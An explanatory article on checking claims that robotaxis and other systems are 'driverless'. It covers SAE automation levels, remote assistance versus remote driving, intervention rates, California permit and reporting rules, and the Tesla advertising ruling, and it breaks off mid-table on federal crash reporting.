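# Verifying public claims about how autonomous a deployed AI system really is

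## What a claim of autonomy asserts

An autonomy claim is a public statement that a system does a task without people, or with people only in stated roles and at a stated rate. Companies make such claims about robotaxis, home robots and, more recently, software agents. The claims are hard to check because the people who help these systems mostly work out of sight, and because the words in a typical claim have more than one meaning.

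Mauricio Peña, chief safety officer of the robotaxi company Waymo, used one such phrase at a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026. He said that remote staff give Waymo's cars guidance but that the car is "always in charge of the dynamic driving task". Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts described the same arrangement as a Waymo that "phones a human friend for help" when it does not know what to do, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026).

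Waymo calls its technology fully autonomous. To an engineer, that can mean that the system does all the driving and brings the car to a safe stop when something breaks. To most other people, it means that no human is involved. Neither Peña nor Markey disputed the basic facts, which make the claim true in the engineer's sense but false in the ordinary one.

### The driving task and the six levels

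Peña's phrase comes from J3016, the vocabulary that the industry and many regulators use for driving automation. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014. The edition current at the time of the hearing was *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

The standard splits driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort is handling the car in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding to overtake. Operational effort is making small, near-automatic corrections to steering and braking. The dynamic driving task covers only the tactical and operational effort, so typing in a destination is not part of it. The task has six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and recognising what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling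 to others with lights or horn.

Every system below the top level also has an operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it to work in. These can include road types, speeds, weather and hours of the day. A geofence, a mapped boundary outside which the system will not operate, is one part of the domain.

Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. This may mean parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on or stopping in the current lane, so a robotaxi that blocks a street may have carried out its fallback as the definition requires.

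The levels follow from who does which of these things.

| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
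| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Only features at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. A level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car, so one car can offer a Level 2 feature on the freeway and a Level 4 feature for parking.

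A driver commutes from a suburban house, along a freeway, to an office downtown in a car with a Level 2 feature. The driver pulls out and switches the feature on, and for half an hour the system steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The driver is still driving during that time, and is responsible for spotting a hazard such as a mattress falling off a truck, whether or not the system brakes. If a camera fails, the driver must take over the whole task immediately.

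On the same commute in a Level 4 robotaxi whose domain covers the whole route, the steering and speed could be identical, but the person in the car is a passenger and may sleep. The system has to deal with the mattress, and if a camera fails, it has to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. At an unannounced construction site, it may stop and wait for a remote worker to suggest a way round, and it is still a Level 4 system under the standard.

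Video of an uneventful half-hour commute, shot from the next lane, would not show the car's level of automation. Checking the driver's seat may not settle the question either. The 2021 edition of SAE J3016 allows a Level 3 vehicle to have nobody at the wheel, provided that someone elsewhere is ready to take over remotely. A Level 4 system on a test car remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, and SAE International says it is incorrect to label such a car Level 2.

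SAE International's standard mentions "autonomous" only as a term to avoid, because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions. SAE's term for a vehicle that does is "cooperative", which arguably describes a robotaxi that needs remote advice to finish some of its trips. The standard also rejects "fully" for a car that works only inside a geofenced city centre, because it reserves full automation for Level 5.

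### What a level leaves open

Critics mainly object that the SAE levels of driving automation describe what a system is designed to do, not how well it does it. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could verify it. A Level 5 feature stays Level 5 even when it meets a road it cannot handle, and a driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver. So a company that calls its system Level 4 is telling the public which tasks it expects the system and any human user to perform, but not how often that expectation holds.

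Evidence that an operation depends on people for fallback disproves a claim to Level 4, though a run of bad driving does not. SAE International gives the example of a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, which makes it Level 3 rather than Level 4. An audit of an autonomy claim therefore consists largely of looking for people on whom the operation depends.

The levels are also used by many people outside the expert audience for whom SAE International wrote them. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the objections to the levels and adds a workshop with seven specialists, which is a small base for the new findings but does not weaken the review. Readers treat the numbers as a ranking, although the standard describes them as categories with no order of merit. The scheme also has little room for arrangements in which a person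 and a machine share control. According to a 2021 survey that the paper cites, 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first Level 3 car had reached the European market. The levels are unlikely to be the only cause of that belief, because product names also contribute to it. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", for example, still needs constant human supervision, as the Office of Senator Ed Markey points out.

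Several organizations have tried simpler schemes. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars for European consumers, distinguishes assisted, automated and autonomous driving, and Germany's highway research institute adopted the same three modes. Researchers who tested alternative names found none that worked well for Levels 2, 3 and 4, where nearly all the disputed claims fall.

In September 2026, SAE International replaced the 2021 edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The 2026 edition keeps the six levels and gives Levels 1 to 5 plainer descriptions that mention the human's part in the driving. It now describes Level 2 as driver support for steering and speed, with continual supervision necessary, and Level 4 as "automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE International cautions that these descriptions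 are not the definitions. Roles still follow the system's design and not its actual performance, so the main criticism stands. On a natural reading, the phrase "to mitigate risk" also leaves open that a Level 4 car might still need a human to drive it for some other purpose, such as getting a stopped car out of the way.

The 2021 wording is still in use. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for automated cars, aligned its legal definitions of remote driver and remote assistant with the 2021 edition, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

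### The people a claim can leave out

J3016 recognises five human roles: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher and remote assistant. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, instead lists operators, supervisors, decision-makers, responders, standbys and maintainers, each of whom may be on site or remote. He argues that a simple choice between "assistant" and "driver" misses what it takes to run such systems. His list is the better guide to an operation as a whole, but for testing a public claim, it helps to go through the jobs in order of how easily the claim's wording can leave each one out.

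A safety driver sits in the driver's seat, watches, and can take over at once. This is the hardest person to hide, and few companies would call a car driverless with one aboard. A safety monitor is an employee in the car who can stop it or call for help but isn't necessarily at the wheel. A company can therefore truthfully say there is "nobody in the driver's seat" when a safety monitor is in the passenger seat.

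A claim that rules out one kind of human involvement can be true of a car that relies on another. "Nobody in the car" can be true when a remote driver steers the car from an office, and "nobody drives it remotely" can be true when the car's system gets answers from a remote assistant. Both can be true of a car that stops and waits for a field crew to drive it back to the depot. Under J3016, even a vehicle designed for driverless operation may have a temporary human driver after a failure, or when conditions briefly fall outside its domain.

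Some workers do the task themselves by controlling the machine. HeraldNet's *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls* describes Alfie, a home robot from Prosper Robotics that mopped floors and loaded a dishwasher while a human operator controlled it from elsewhere. The company was open about this, but the man whose kitchen it cleaned still seemed to forget at times that a person was involved. A stranger watching a video of the robot, without being told about the operator, therefore has little chance of guessing that there is one.

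### Remote driving and remote assistance

Peña's defence depends on how J3016 distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a person who is not at the car's own controls performs some or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. The remote driver can overrule the system on steering and speed. SAE International adds that "remote driving is not driving automation". In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the system information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The system performs the whole driving task, even while it receives the advice.

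The standard gives two examples of assistance. In one, a car cannot find a way past unannounced roadworks, and a remote assistant supplies a new path, which the system then drives. In the other, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the system to proceed.

The case of the bag is close to the line between assistance and driving, because a human recognised the object and recognising objects is one of the six subtasks of driving. It counts as assistance because the car had already stopped by itself, the human helped in response to an event, and the system carried out the manoeuvre. Those differences are real, but the advice can still cause harm. If the bag has a block of concrete in it, the instruction to proceed may send the car into it.

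Koopman makes the same complaint about the whole industry in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. He writes that every company serious about robotaxis has remote staff, some of whom have steering wheels and either drive or watch continuously like a safety driver. Many large companies maintain that their remote staff only offer hints on demand and so have no part in safety. He thinks this position leaves nobody accountable when a hint is wrong.

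Authorities also define remote driving differently. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary (BSI, 2023) counts a person as driving remotely even if they only watch the road from beyond line of sight, ready for an immediate, safety-critical intervention. Its previous version used the J3016 wording. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles allow a "remote intervention operator" to take over the tasks of an on-board operator but not to drive the vehicle, as the French transport directorate explains (DGITM, 2024). "We do no remote driving" is therefore a slightly different claim in London than in San Francisco, and a reader needs to know which definition the company is using.

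### Four parts that can be checked separately

A claim that is precise enough to test has four parts:

1. which task the system does;
2. under what conditions;
3. with which people, in which roles;
4. how often those people act, per unit of work.

Each part can be true while another is false or missing. Peña described the task exactly and named one human role, guidance, but gave no conditions and said only that the car asks for guidance "in certain situations", not how often. A complete version might read: "On city streets in Phoenix, in any weather but dust storms, our cars perform the whole driving task with nobody aboard. Per thousand miles, remote assistants answer X requests, remote drivers move Y stopped cars, and field crews retrieve Z." Someone could check each part of that statement separately, using different evidence for each.

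The fourth part is an intervention rate, which is the number of human interventions divided by a stated amount of work. It is the easiest part to distort. Suppose a hundred robotaxis each run for ten hours in one day. Together they complete 2,000 trips and cover 10,000 miles in 1,000 hours of operation. Remote drivers move a car 4 times, field crews retrieve a car 6 times, and remote assistants answer 400 requests.

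| People counted | Actions | Miles per action | Trips per action | Hours per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote drivers | 4 | 2,500 | 500 | 250 |
| Remote drivers and field crews | 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Those two and remote assistants | 410 | 24 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The company can report anywhere from 24 to 2,500 miles between human actions for the same cars, depending on which people it counts. The unit also matters. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the assistants work for a little over three hours in total, and the company can truthfully say that its cars run without remote assistance 99.7 percent of the time. If the 400 requests come from only 150 difficult trips, it can say that 92.5 percent of trips need no assistance. A competitor with an identical operation could report one human action every 24 miles and look far worse.

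The definition of the event can also change the figure. California used to require test companies to report every disengagement, a switch from automated to manual driving, including precautionary ones. Its 2026 rules require reports only when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure because, in the California DMV's view, the old count "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The change may be justified, but it means that a company's figure can drop without any improvement in its cars, and that nobody can compare the new numbers with the old ones.

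An intervention rate also doesn't count people who only watch. If a safety driver supervises a car continuously for a thousand hours and never touches the wheel, the intervention rate is zero. The third part of the claim therefore has to account for the driver, because the rate, which is the fourth part, doesn't.

### Autonomy, safety and capability

How much a system does alone, how much harm it causes, and how hard a job it can manage are separate questions. Public arguments about robotaxis constantly confuse them.

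Under J3016, a level implies no judgment of performance, and SAE International warns that it would be wrong to call a feature unsafe because it turns out to be Level 3 and not Level 4. A Level 2 car with an attentive driver can be safe for the people around it and have an excellent record. Much of the credit may belong to the driver, so the record is weak evidence of how the car would perform alone. An unsupervised system that misjudges cyclists is dangerous, and more so because nobody is there to catch the error.

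A system's level of autonomy also doesn't measure its capability. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, but they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers, away from traffic and weather, which is easy enough for old technology. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and rain has a far harder task. A small domain doesn't prove that a system is weak either, because a company may restrict where its cars go for commercial reasons, such as expected revenue or how much risk it will accept.

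Intervention rates can cause the same confusion. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman says that frequent calls for remote assistance may hurt a fleet's economics but are not in themselves a safety problem. He says the danger is a car that should call but doesn't, and is "driving confused without realizing it". An engineer can reduce calls by improving the system or by raising the threshold at which it asks for help. Both changes make the fleet look more autonomous, but the second may make it less safe.

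## Permits and marketing rules: what a company must show before it says "driverless"

Permits are the easiest evidence to check about an autonomy claim, because regulators often publish lists of the companies that hold them, but it is easy to read too much into them. A permit shows that a company made certain statements about its cars to an official and that the official accepted them. It may also show that the cars drive themselves, depending on what the company had to submit.

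California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the country. According to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles for a permit.

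### Three stages

A company must test with a driver, then without one, before it can apply for deployment, which means running its cars outside a testing programme. The mileages below are for light vehicles that need no driver. Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles at each step, and low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles.

| Stage | Driver's seat | Miles needed first | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
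| Testing with a driver | Trained test driver | None on public roads | Forbidden |
| Driverless testing | May be empty | 50,000 with a test driver | Forbidden |
| Driverless deployment | May be empty | 50,000 under the driverless testing permit | A separate regulator decides |

The first permit is evidence that a company is trying to build a self-driving car, but it is very little evidence of how autonomous the car is. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a car can count as an autonomous test vehicle even if a person supervises it constantly. It also counts if its maker designed it "with the goal" of reaching Level 3, 4 or 5. The company must first test the car in controlled conditions that resemble the roads where it will drive, and the company itself decides whether the car is safe to take onto those roads.

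For driverless testing, the company certifies that its cars can operate with nobody in the driver's seat and that the technology meets Level 4 or 5. It also submits its autonomous mileage and a year of crash reports, hard-braking events and system failures. The system failure data replaced the old disengagement count. The DMV can ask for more information. The manufacturer still assigns the Level 4 label, as it does under SAE International's standard, but a regulator now has some data to compare it with.

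Deployment has the most demanding test. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain, and to sign its reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied from the testing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of causing an accident, injury or death. The law firm Covington points out that the rules never define that phrase, which leaves the agency considerable discretion.

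Even a California deployment permit doesn't always mean "driverless". It can cover Level 3 systems, which need someone in the driver's seat ready to take over. Mercedes-Benz obtained one in 2023 for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. Anyone who reads that a company is "permitted to deploy autonomous vehicles in California" should check which version of the permit it holds.

### What 50,000 miles can show

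Ten cars that each cover 100 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in 50 days. Sidley quotes a summary of statistical research which found that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. The two phases total 100,000 miles, less than a thousandth of the lower figure.

That objection concerns safety. The mileage is a little more useful as evidence of autonomy, but the rules set no maximum number of failures for the first 50,000 miles. A car whose test driver had to take over because of a system failure every 50 miles would record 1,000 failures and still meet the mileage requirement. The DMV could refuse the application, but it would have to rely on its own judgment.

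The second 50,000 miles are better evidence because the company can run them with an empty driver's seat. But the miles still count as autonomous if a safety monitor sits in the passenger seat or a remote assistant advises the car. A company could honestly complete this phase with a safety monitor in every car and a request for remote help every few miles.

### The safety case

The 2026 rules also require every applicant to describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. Covington counts 14 areas that the safety case must address, most of them about engineering and management, such as cybersecurity, maintenance and software testing.

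One area, remote operations, bears directly on autonomy claims, and applicants for driverless permits have to cover it. Under the testing rules of the California DMV, the company must explain:

- what triggers a request for remote assistance, and how fast staff respond;
- what the remote worker can see, such as camera feeds and the car's speed;
- the average and maximum delay on the connection;
- how it trains remote drivers and assistants.

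A separate part of the application calls for photographs of the equipment that remote staff use, such as screens, steering wheels, joysticks or keyboards. These photographs may be the most revealing evidence in the file. A company that says its staff only offer advice would need to explain why the photographs showed steering wheels and pedals.

The list of topics doesn't include how often remote staff help, so a complete application can leave that rate out. The company must explain how it decides how many remote staff to have on duty. An official could perhaps roughly estimate the rate from that explanation, but an outsider could not.

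The safety case is also limited as proof because the DMV receives a description of the argument but not all the evidence behind it. In its reasons for the rules, the California DMV says that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous" and that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. It also dropped a proposal that companies resubmit the safety case within ten business days of any material change, after commenters objected that nobody could say what "material" meant. The agency may bring in outside experts, but they are bound by confidentiality terms and trade secret law protects much of what they read, so the public learns that the DMV accepted a safety case but not what was in it.

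These private statements carry more weight than a press release because a company can be penalized for getting them wrong. Under its deployment rules, the California DMV can suspend a permit, after 30 days' notice, if a company submits incorrect or misleading information. It can suspend the permit immediately if the company has misrepresented information about the safety of its driving system.

### Where a permit stops applying

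A permit covers particular cars in particular conditions, so a permit for San Francisco is not evidence about the same company's cars in Los Angeles. Seven kinds of change require a new application. The two that matter most to a public claim are a new geographic area and a different automation level. The other five are a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, different days or hours, the removal of a restriction, and a new make or model of vehicle. For any of these changes, the company must drive another 25,000 miles, describe its safety case again, and get the DMV's approval before deploying the changed service.

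New driving software isn't among the seven changes. The company gives the DMV its software version when it applies for a testing permit, but it can later replace the software without applying again, unless the new version also changes one of the listed conditions. Delaying every update would also delay safety fixes, but the current rule means that the test miles behind a two-year-old permit may come from a system that no longer exists.

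Adding remote staff isn't one of the seven changes either. A company has to notify the DMV of changes to its remote drivers and assistants, but it doesn't need new approval if its cars start requesting help twice as often.

### People the law requires

California's rules require some human involvement. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying to run light driverless vehicles have had to certify that they have a telephone line for emergency services whenever a car is on the road. Remote staff must answer within 30 seconds and know what is happening around the car. One of them must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

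A fire chief or police dispatcher can send a company an emergency geofencing message that marks out an area, such as the one around a burning building. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The rule doesn't set a deadline for the cars to get out, but the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate the zone.

Under these rules, a "driverless" robotaxi service in California can run cars with nobody in the driver's seat, but it must still have people on duty. A company that advertises a service "without humans" there is therefore wrong about its own operation, whatever its intervention rate. The requirement doesn't count against the technology, since a fire chief needs someone to call however well the car drives.

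### A permit for remote drivers, a driving licence for assistants

The rules distinguish remote staff who drive the vehicle from those who only advise. A remote driver needs a DMV permit. The company must give the DMV the driver's name and licence number, and the driver must have held a licence for three years with a nearly clean record and have no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs training, certification by the company and a valid driving licence, but no permit.

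The California DMV originally proposed requiring permits for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Commenters objected that assistants don't drive, and that the permit exists so the agency can monitor driving records. The DMV agreed, writing that assistants provide guidance while the vehicle "retains continuous control of the driving function". It added that assistants change jobs so often that individual permits would burden the industry.

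The argument holds for a worker who tells a stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag. It is weaker for some of the other powers assistants have, since the final rules require that they be able to immobilise a car and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. Stopping a moving car in a traffic lane can cause a crash, and a bad driving record seems as relevant to that decision as to remote steering. Koopman's complaint that nobody is accountable for a wrong hint also applies, because the DMV can act against the company but has no permit to take away from the assistant who gave the hint.

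In California, a company needs remote driver permits for staff who drive cars remotely on public roads. If it holds such permits but says "we do no remote driving", it has a contradiction to explain. Having no permits supports the claim, but only if the company has classified its own workers correctly.

The licence requirement also partly addresses the controversy over where these assistants work. Sidley writes that perhaps nothing at a recent Senate hearing drew more attention than the acknowledgement that staff outside the United States were supporting robotaxis. The testing rules require a "valid driver's license" without naming a country, and require the company to record which jurisdiction issued it, so an assistant abroad with a foreign licence may well qualify.

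### When the maker's label doesn't count

A company could try to avoid these requirements by calling its system driver assistance. Level 2 features need no autonomous vehicle permit, so the company has a reason to tell the regulator its system is Level 2 while telling customers it is more autonomous than that.

Under the 2026 rules, the California DMV may rely on "any relevant information" to decide whether a vehicle has Level 3, 4 or 5 features. The examples in its testing rules are demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other agencies, and media sources. If a company registered its cars as Level 2 and then published a video of one crossing San Francisco with nobody inside, the DMV could use the video as evidence that the company needs a permit.

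It is unclear how far this power reaches, because the definition includes vehicles designed "with the goal" of Level 3 or higher. On a broad reading, a maker states such a goal if it sells a supervised system and publicly promises that the same cars will one day drive unsupervised. A narrower reading considers only the feature that the driver can switch on today, which fits better with how SAE International assigns levels. The rule lets the DMV look beyond the maker's label but does not specify how much weight to give a news report or a promise.

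### A second regulator for paying passengers

A paid driverless service in California needs approval from two agencies. The DMV issues permits to put the cars on the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission licenses companies that carry passengers for payment. The DMV's rules state that its permits don't replace any other licence, and Covington notes that the 2026 rules don't change the commission's requirements for robotaxi companies.

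The type of licence a company holds can reveal a lot about its driverless claim. In August 2023, for example, Waymo won the commission's approval to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

Tesla instead got a charter-party carrier permit from the commission in March 2025, the kind limousine services hold. That July, the commission said the permit did not allow Tesla to carry the public in autonomous vehicles, with or without a driver. Around the same time, Tesla began its Bay Area rides with an employee at the wheel and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on, so they were legally chauffeured trips in a car with driver assistance.

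Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, opened rides in San Francisco to some members of the public in November 2025. Its vehicle has no steering wheel, but Zoox was still operating under the DMV's testing rules, and the rides were free, as those rules require.

In late 2025, Tesla charged for rides with a human driver, while Zoox gave free rides without one. A fare is evidence that a company has a licence to charge, but not of whether a human is driving. These arrangements can change within months, so anyone checking a current service should look up the company with both agencies and see which permit it holds.

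### The case against "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California uses permits to regulate what companies do with their cars, and it also regulates what manufacturers call them. Section 11713 of the state's Vehicle Code forbids manufacturers and dealers to make untrue or misleading statements in advertising, and the DMV used its power over their licences to enforce this rule against Tesla.

From May 2021, Tesla's website offered driver-assistance features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) states that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared, and still could not in December 2025.

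The DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences in November 2023. An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026).

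Tesla argued in its defence that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. That argument concerns fairness to Tesla and has no bearing on whether the names were accurate. The delay does show why it is risky to treat a regulator's silence as approval, because the DMV did not act against "Autopilot" for about nine years, or "Full Self-Driving" for about seven, before it filed the accusations.

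The judge proposed to suspend both licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so Tesla could keep building cars, and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

Tesla complied and discontinued Autopilot in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). It did so in both the United States and Canada, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026). On 17 February, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that there would be no suspension.

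Four days earlier, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding, so its compliance was not an admission. It filed the suit in the Superior Court of California, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In the filing, Tesla calls the ruling "factually wrong" and "legally flawed" and says the agency "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026).

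The judge found both names misleading, but Tesla could keep "Full Self-Driving" because it had already added the word "(Supervised)". According to KFI AM 640, Tesla had introduced that label more than two years earlier and used it inconsistently. Buyers in California can still see a product name that describes a car that drives itself, corrected only by the last word. The DMV accepted that correction as sufficient, which is defensible in a full advertisement but less so in conversation, where people tend to drop "(Supervised)".

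The DMV compared what the names implied about the human's role with the role the human actually had, so the case didn't require anyone to measure how well the cars drive. Anyone can make the same comparison with an advertisement and an owner's manual.

The DMV's current advertising rule works similarly. A manufacturer may advertise a vehicle as autonomous only if the vehicle meets the legal definition and the manufacturer held the right permit when it built it. Using any term that would probably lead "a reasonably prudent person" to believe a vehicle is autonomous counts as advertising it as autonomous. But the rule covers advertising "for the sale or lease of a vehicle", and a robotaxi company sells rides. A misleading claim about the rides would be illegal only if it broke another law, such as the general law on false advertising. The legal definition of "autonomous" also follows engineers'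 usage rather than ordinary usage and includes cars that receive remote assistance, so even a perfectly enforced rule would allow such cars to be advertised as autonomous.

### Federal rules

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, sets vehicle standards and can order recalls, but it does not license automated driving. For nearly a decade it has encouraged companies to publish Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments, which Covington says tend to be high-level narratives. NHTSA neither approves these documents nor comments on them, so a company's claim that it "submitted its safety assessment to NHTSA" is evidence only that it wrote one.

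Congress could weaken state permits without creating a federal licence to replace them. The SELF DRIVE Act, which was before Congress when Sidley wrote its analysis in spring 2026, would stop states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems into interstate commerce if the manufacturer has developed a safety case. The bill could affect California's permit for remote drivers, depending on whether such a permit restricts the introduction of a driving system or only regulates the people who work with it. Sidley expects the law to raise this sort of question. If the courts decided that the permit restricts introduction, the public would lose one of the few official records of who drives these cars remotely.

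Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, vowed to take legal action against the state rules. Covington also warns that some of the design requirements, including the light that shows when the system is driving, may intrude on NHTSA's authority.

### Texas and the United Kingdom

Texas relies more on the company's own statements. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, the state began requiring authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026. The applicant states, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device, and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. It also supplies a plan for emergency services. Texas sets no minimum test mileage. The state can suspend or restrict an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, so most of its scrutiny comes after the cars are on the road.

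Like Texas, California takes the manufacturer's word for the automation level, so the two states differ less than they first appear to. But California also requires the company to submit test data and a safety case, and to satisfy an official before the service starts. "Authorised in Texas" is therefore weaker evidence than "permitted in California", although a company that makes a false statement to either state could lose its permission to operate.

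The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further on language by creating two criminal marketing offences. Section 78 lets the government reserve certain words and symbols for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence to use them to promote any other vehicle. Section 79 covers communications, whatever their wording, that are likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Both offences apply to businesses generally, so a dealer could commit one as well as a manufacturer.

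The Act also defines autonomy more strictly than California's rules do. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. That excludes a car that a remote worker constantly watches, ready to stop it, even if the worker never does. The definition does not appear to exclude a car whose remote assistant only responds to requests the car sends, so a service like the one Peña described could still qualify.

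British companies have had time to prepare for these offences. The government consulted in summer 2025 on which terms to reserve, and planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

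## Mandatory reports of takeovers and crashes

A company gets its permit before its service starts, so the permit can't show how much its cars later rely on people. Reports about cars already on the road might show this. In the United States, the California DMV used to collect counts of test drivers' takeovers, and NHTSA collects crash reports. Both agencies wanted to find unsafe systems, and neither designed its reports to check claims about autonomy.

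### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, every company that tested automated cars on California's roads had to report its disengagements and test miles to the DMV once a year. Anyone could use these reports to rank the companies by miles per disengagement. A high number seemed to mean that a car rarely needed a human.

The companies had some freedom over what to count. The old regulation defined a disengagement as a switch to manual driving because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over at once, and the company judged when safety required it. The California DMV later described the same rule more broadly, as a duty to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that read the rule that way would have reported far more disengagements than one that followed the narrower wording.

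Suppose a company's test drivers take over 200 times in 100,000 miles. Engineers replay each case in a simulator and conclude that the car would have coped without help in 180 of them. If the company reports all 200 takeovers, its cars average 500 miles per disengagement. If it reports only the 20 it thinks safety required, the same cars average 5,000. Nobody outside the company can check the simulator.

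Routes also distorted the ratio. A car on wide suburban streets meets fewer double-parked trucks than a car in central San Francisco, and the ratio was not adjusted for that difference. If a company moved its testing downtown because its system was improving, its ratio could get worse.

The measure also penalised caution. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would record more disengagements than a rival that told them to wait and see what the car did. The rival's cars would look more autonomous while putting other road users at greater risk. The rival could improve its figure further just by changing its instructions to staff.

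Finally, the reports covered only testing. Once a company moved on to deployment, which is when the public starts to hear the word "driverless", the reports no longer included its miles and takeovers. Even so, they were the closest thing any American regulator had to a compulsory, public intervention rate, and they showed that test drivers at particular companies were still taking over.

### What California counts now

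Commenters on the DMV's draft rules proposed the replacement, a count of test drivers' takeovers after system failures. They argued that the old reports were burdensome and full of routine events unrelated to safety. A system failure here means a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

The new count leaves out many uninformative events, but it may also leave out some of the most useful ones. For example, a test car might mistake a cyclist for a signpost and drive towards her until the test driver grabs the wheel, even though every sensor and computer is working normally. This was clearly a disengagement under the old rule, but the company could now argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV might disagree, since "degradation" is a loose word, but it would first have to learn about the event.

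California also has a new measure called vehicle immobilisation, which applies only to cars in driverless operation and depends on whether the car needed "manual intervention". The California DMV says this includes a person driving the car with its own controls, or a remote driver supporting a car that has no controls. These events bear directly on a claim that a car needs nobody to drive it, and the disengagement reports were never likely to capture them well.

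Neither measure counts routine remote assistance. When a car stops for an empty bag, sends a question to a remote assistant and drives on, no test driver has taken over and nobody has driven the car manually. The imaginary fleet in the first section made 400 such requests in a day, and all 400 could be missing from both counts. The DMV now receives operating data monthly or quarterly, and it can ask a company about specific incidents on public roads, including any remote help involved. But this doesn't give it a regular count of the remote help that led to no incident.

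### The federal crash order

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named, 106 of them in May 2026. The list includes makers of both Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems. Private owners don't have to report anything.

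What a company must report depends on how bad the crash was and which kind of system the car had.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report | Report | Five days after the company learns of it |
| A vehicle towed away | Report | No report | Five days |
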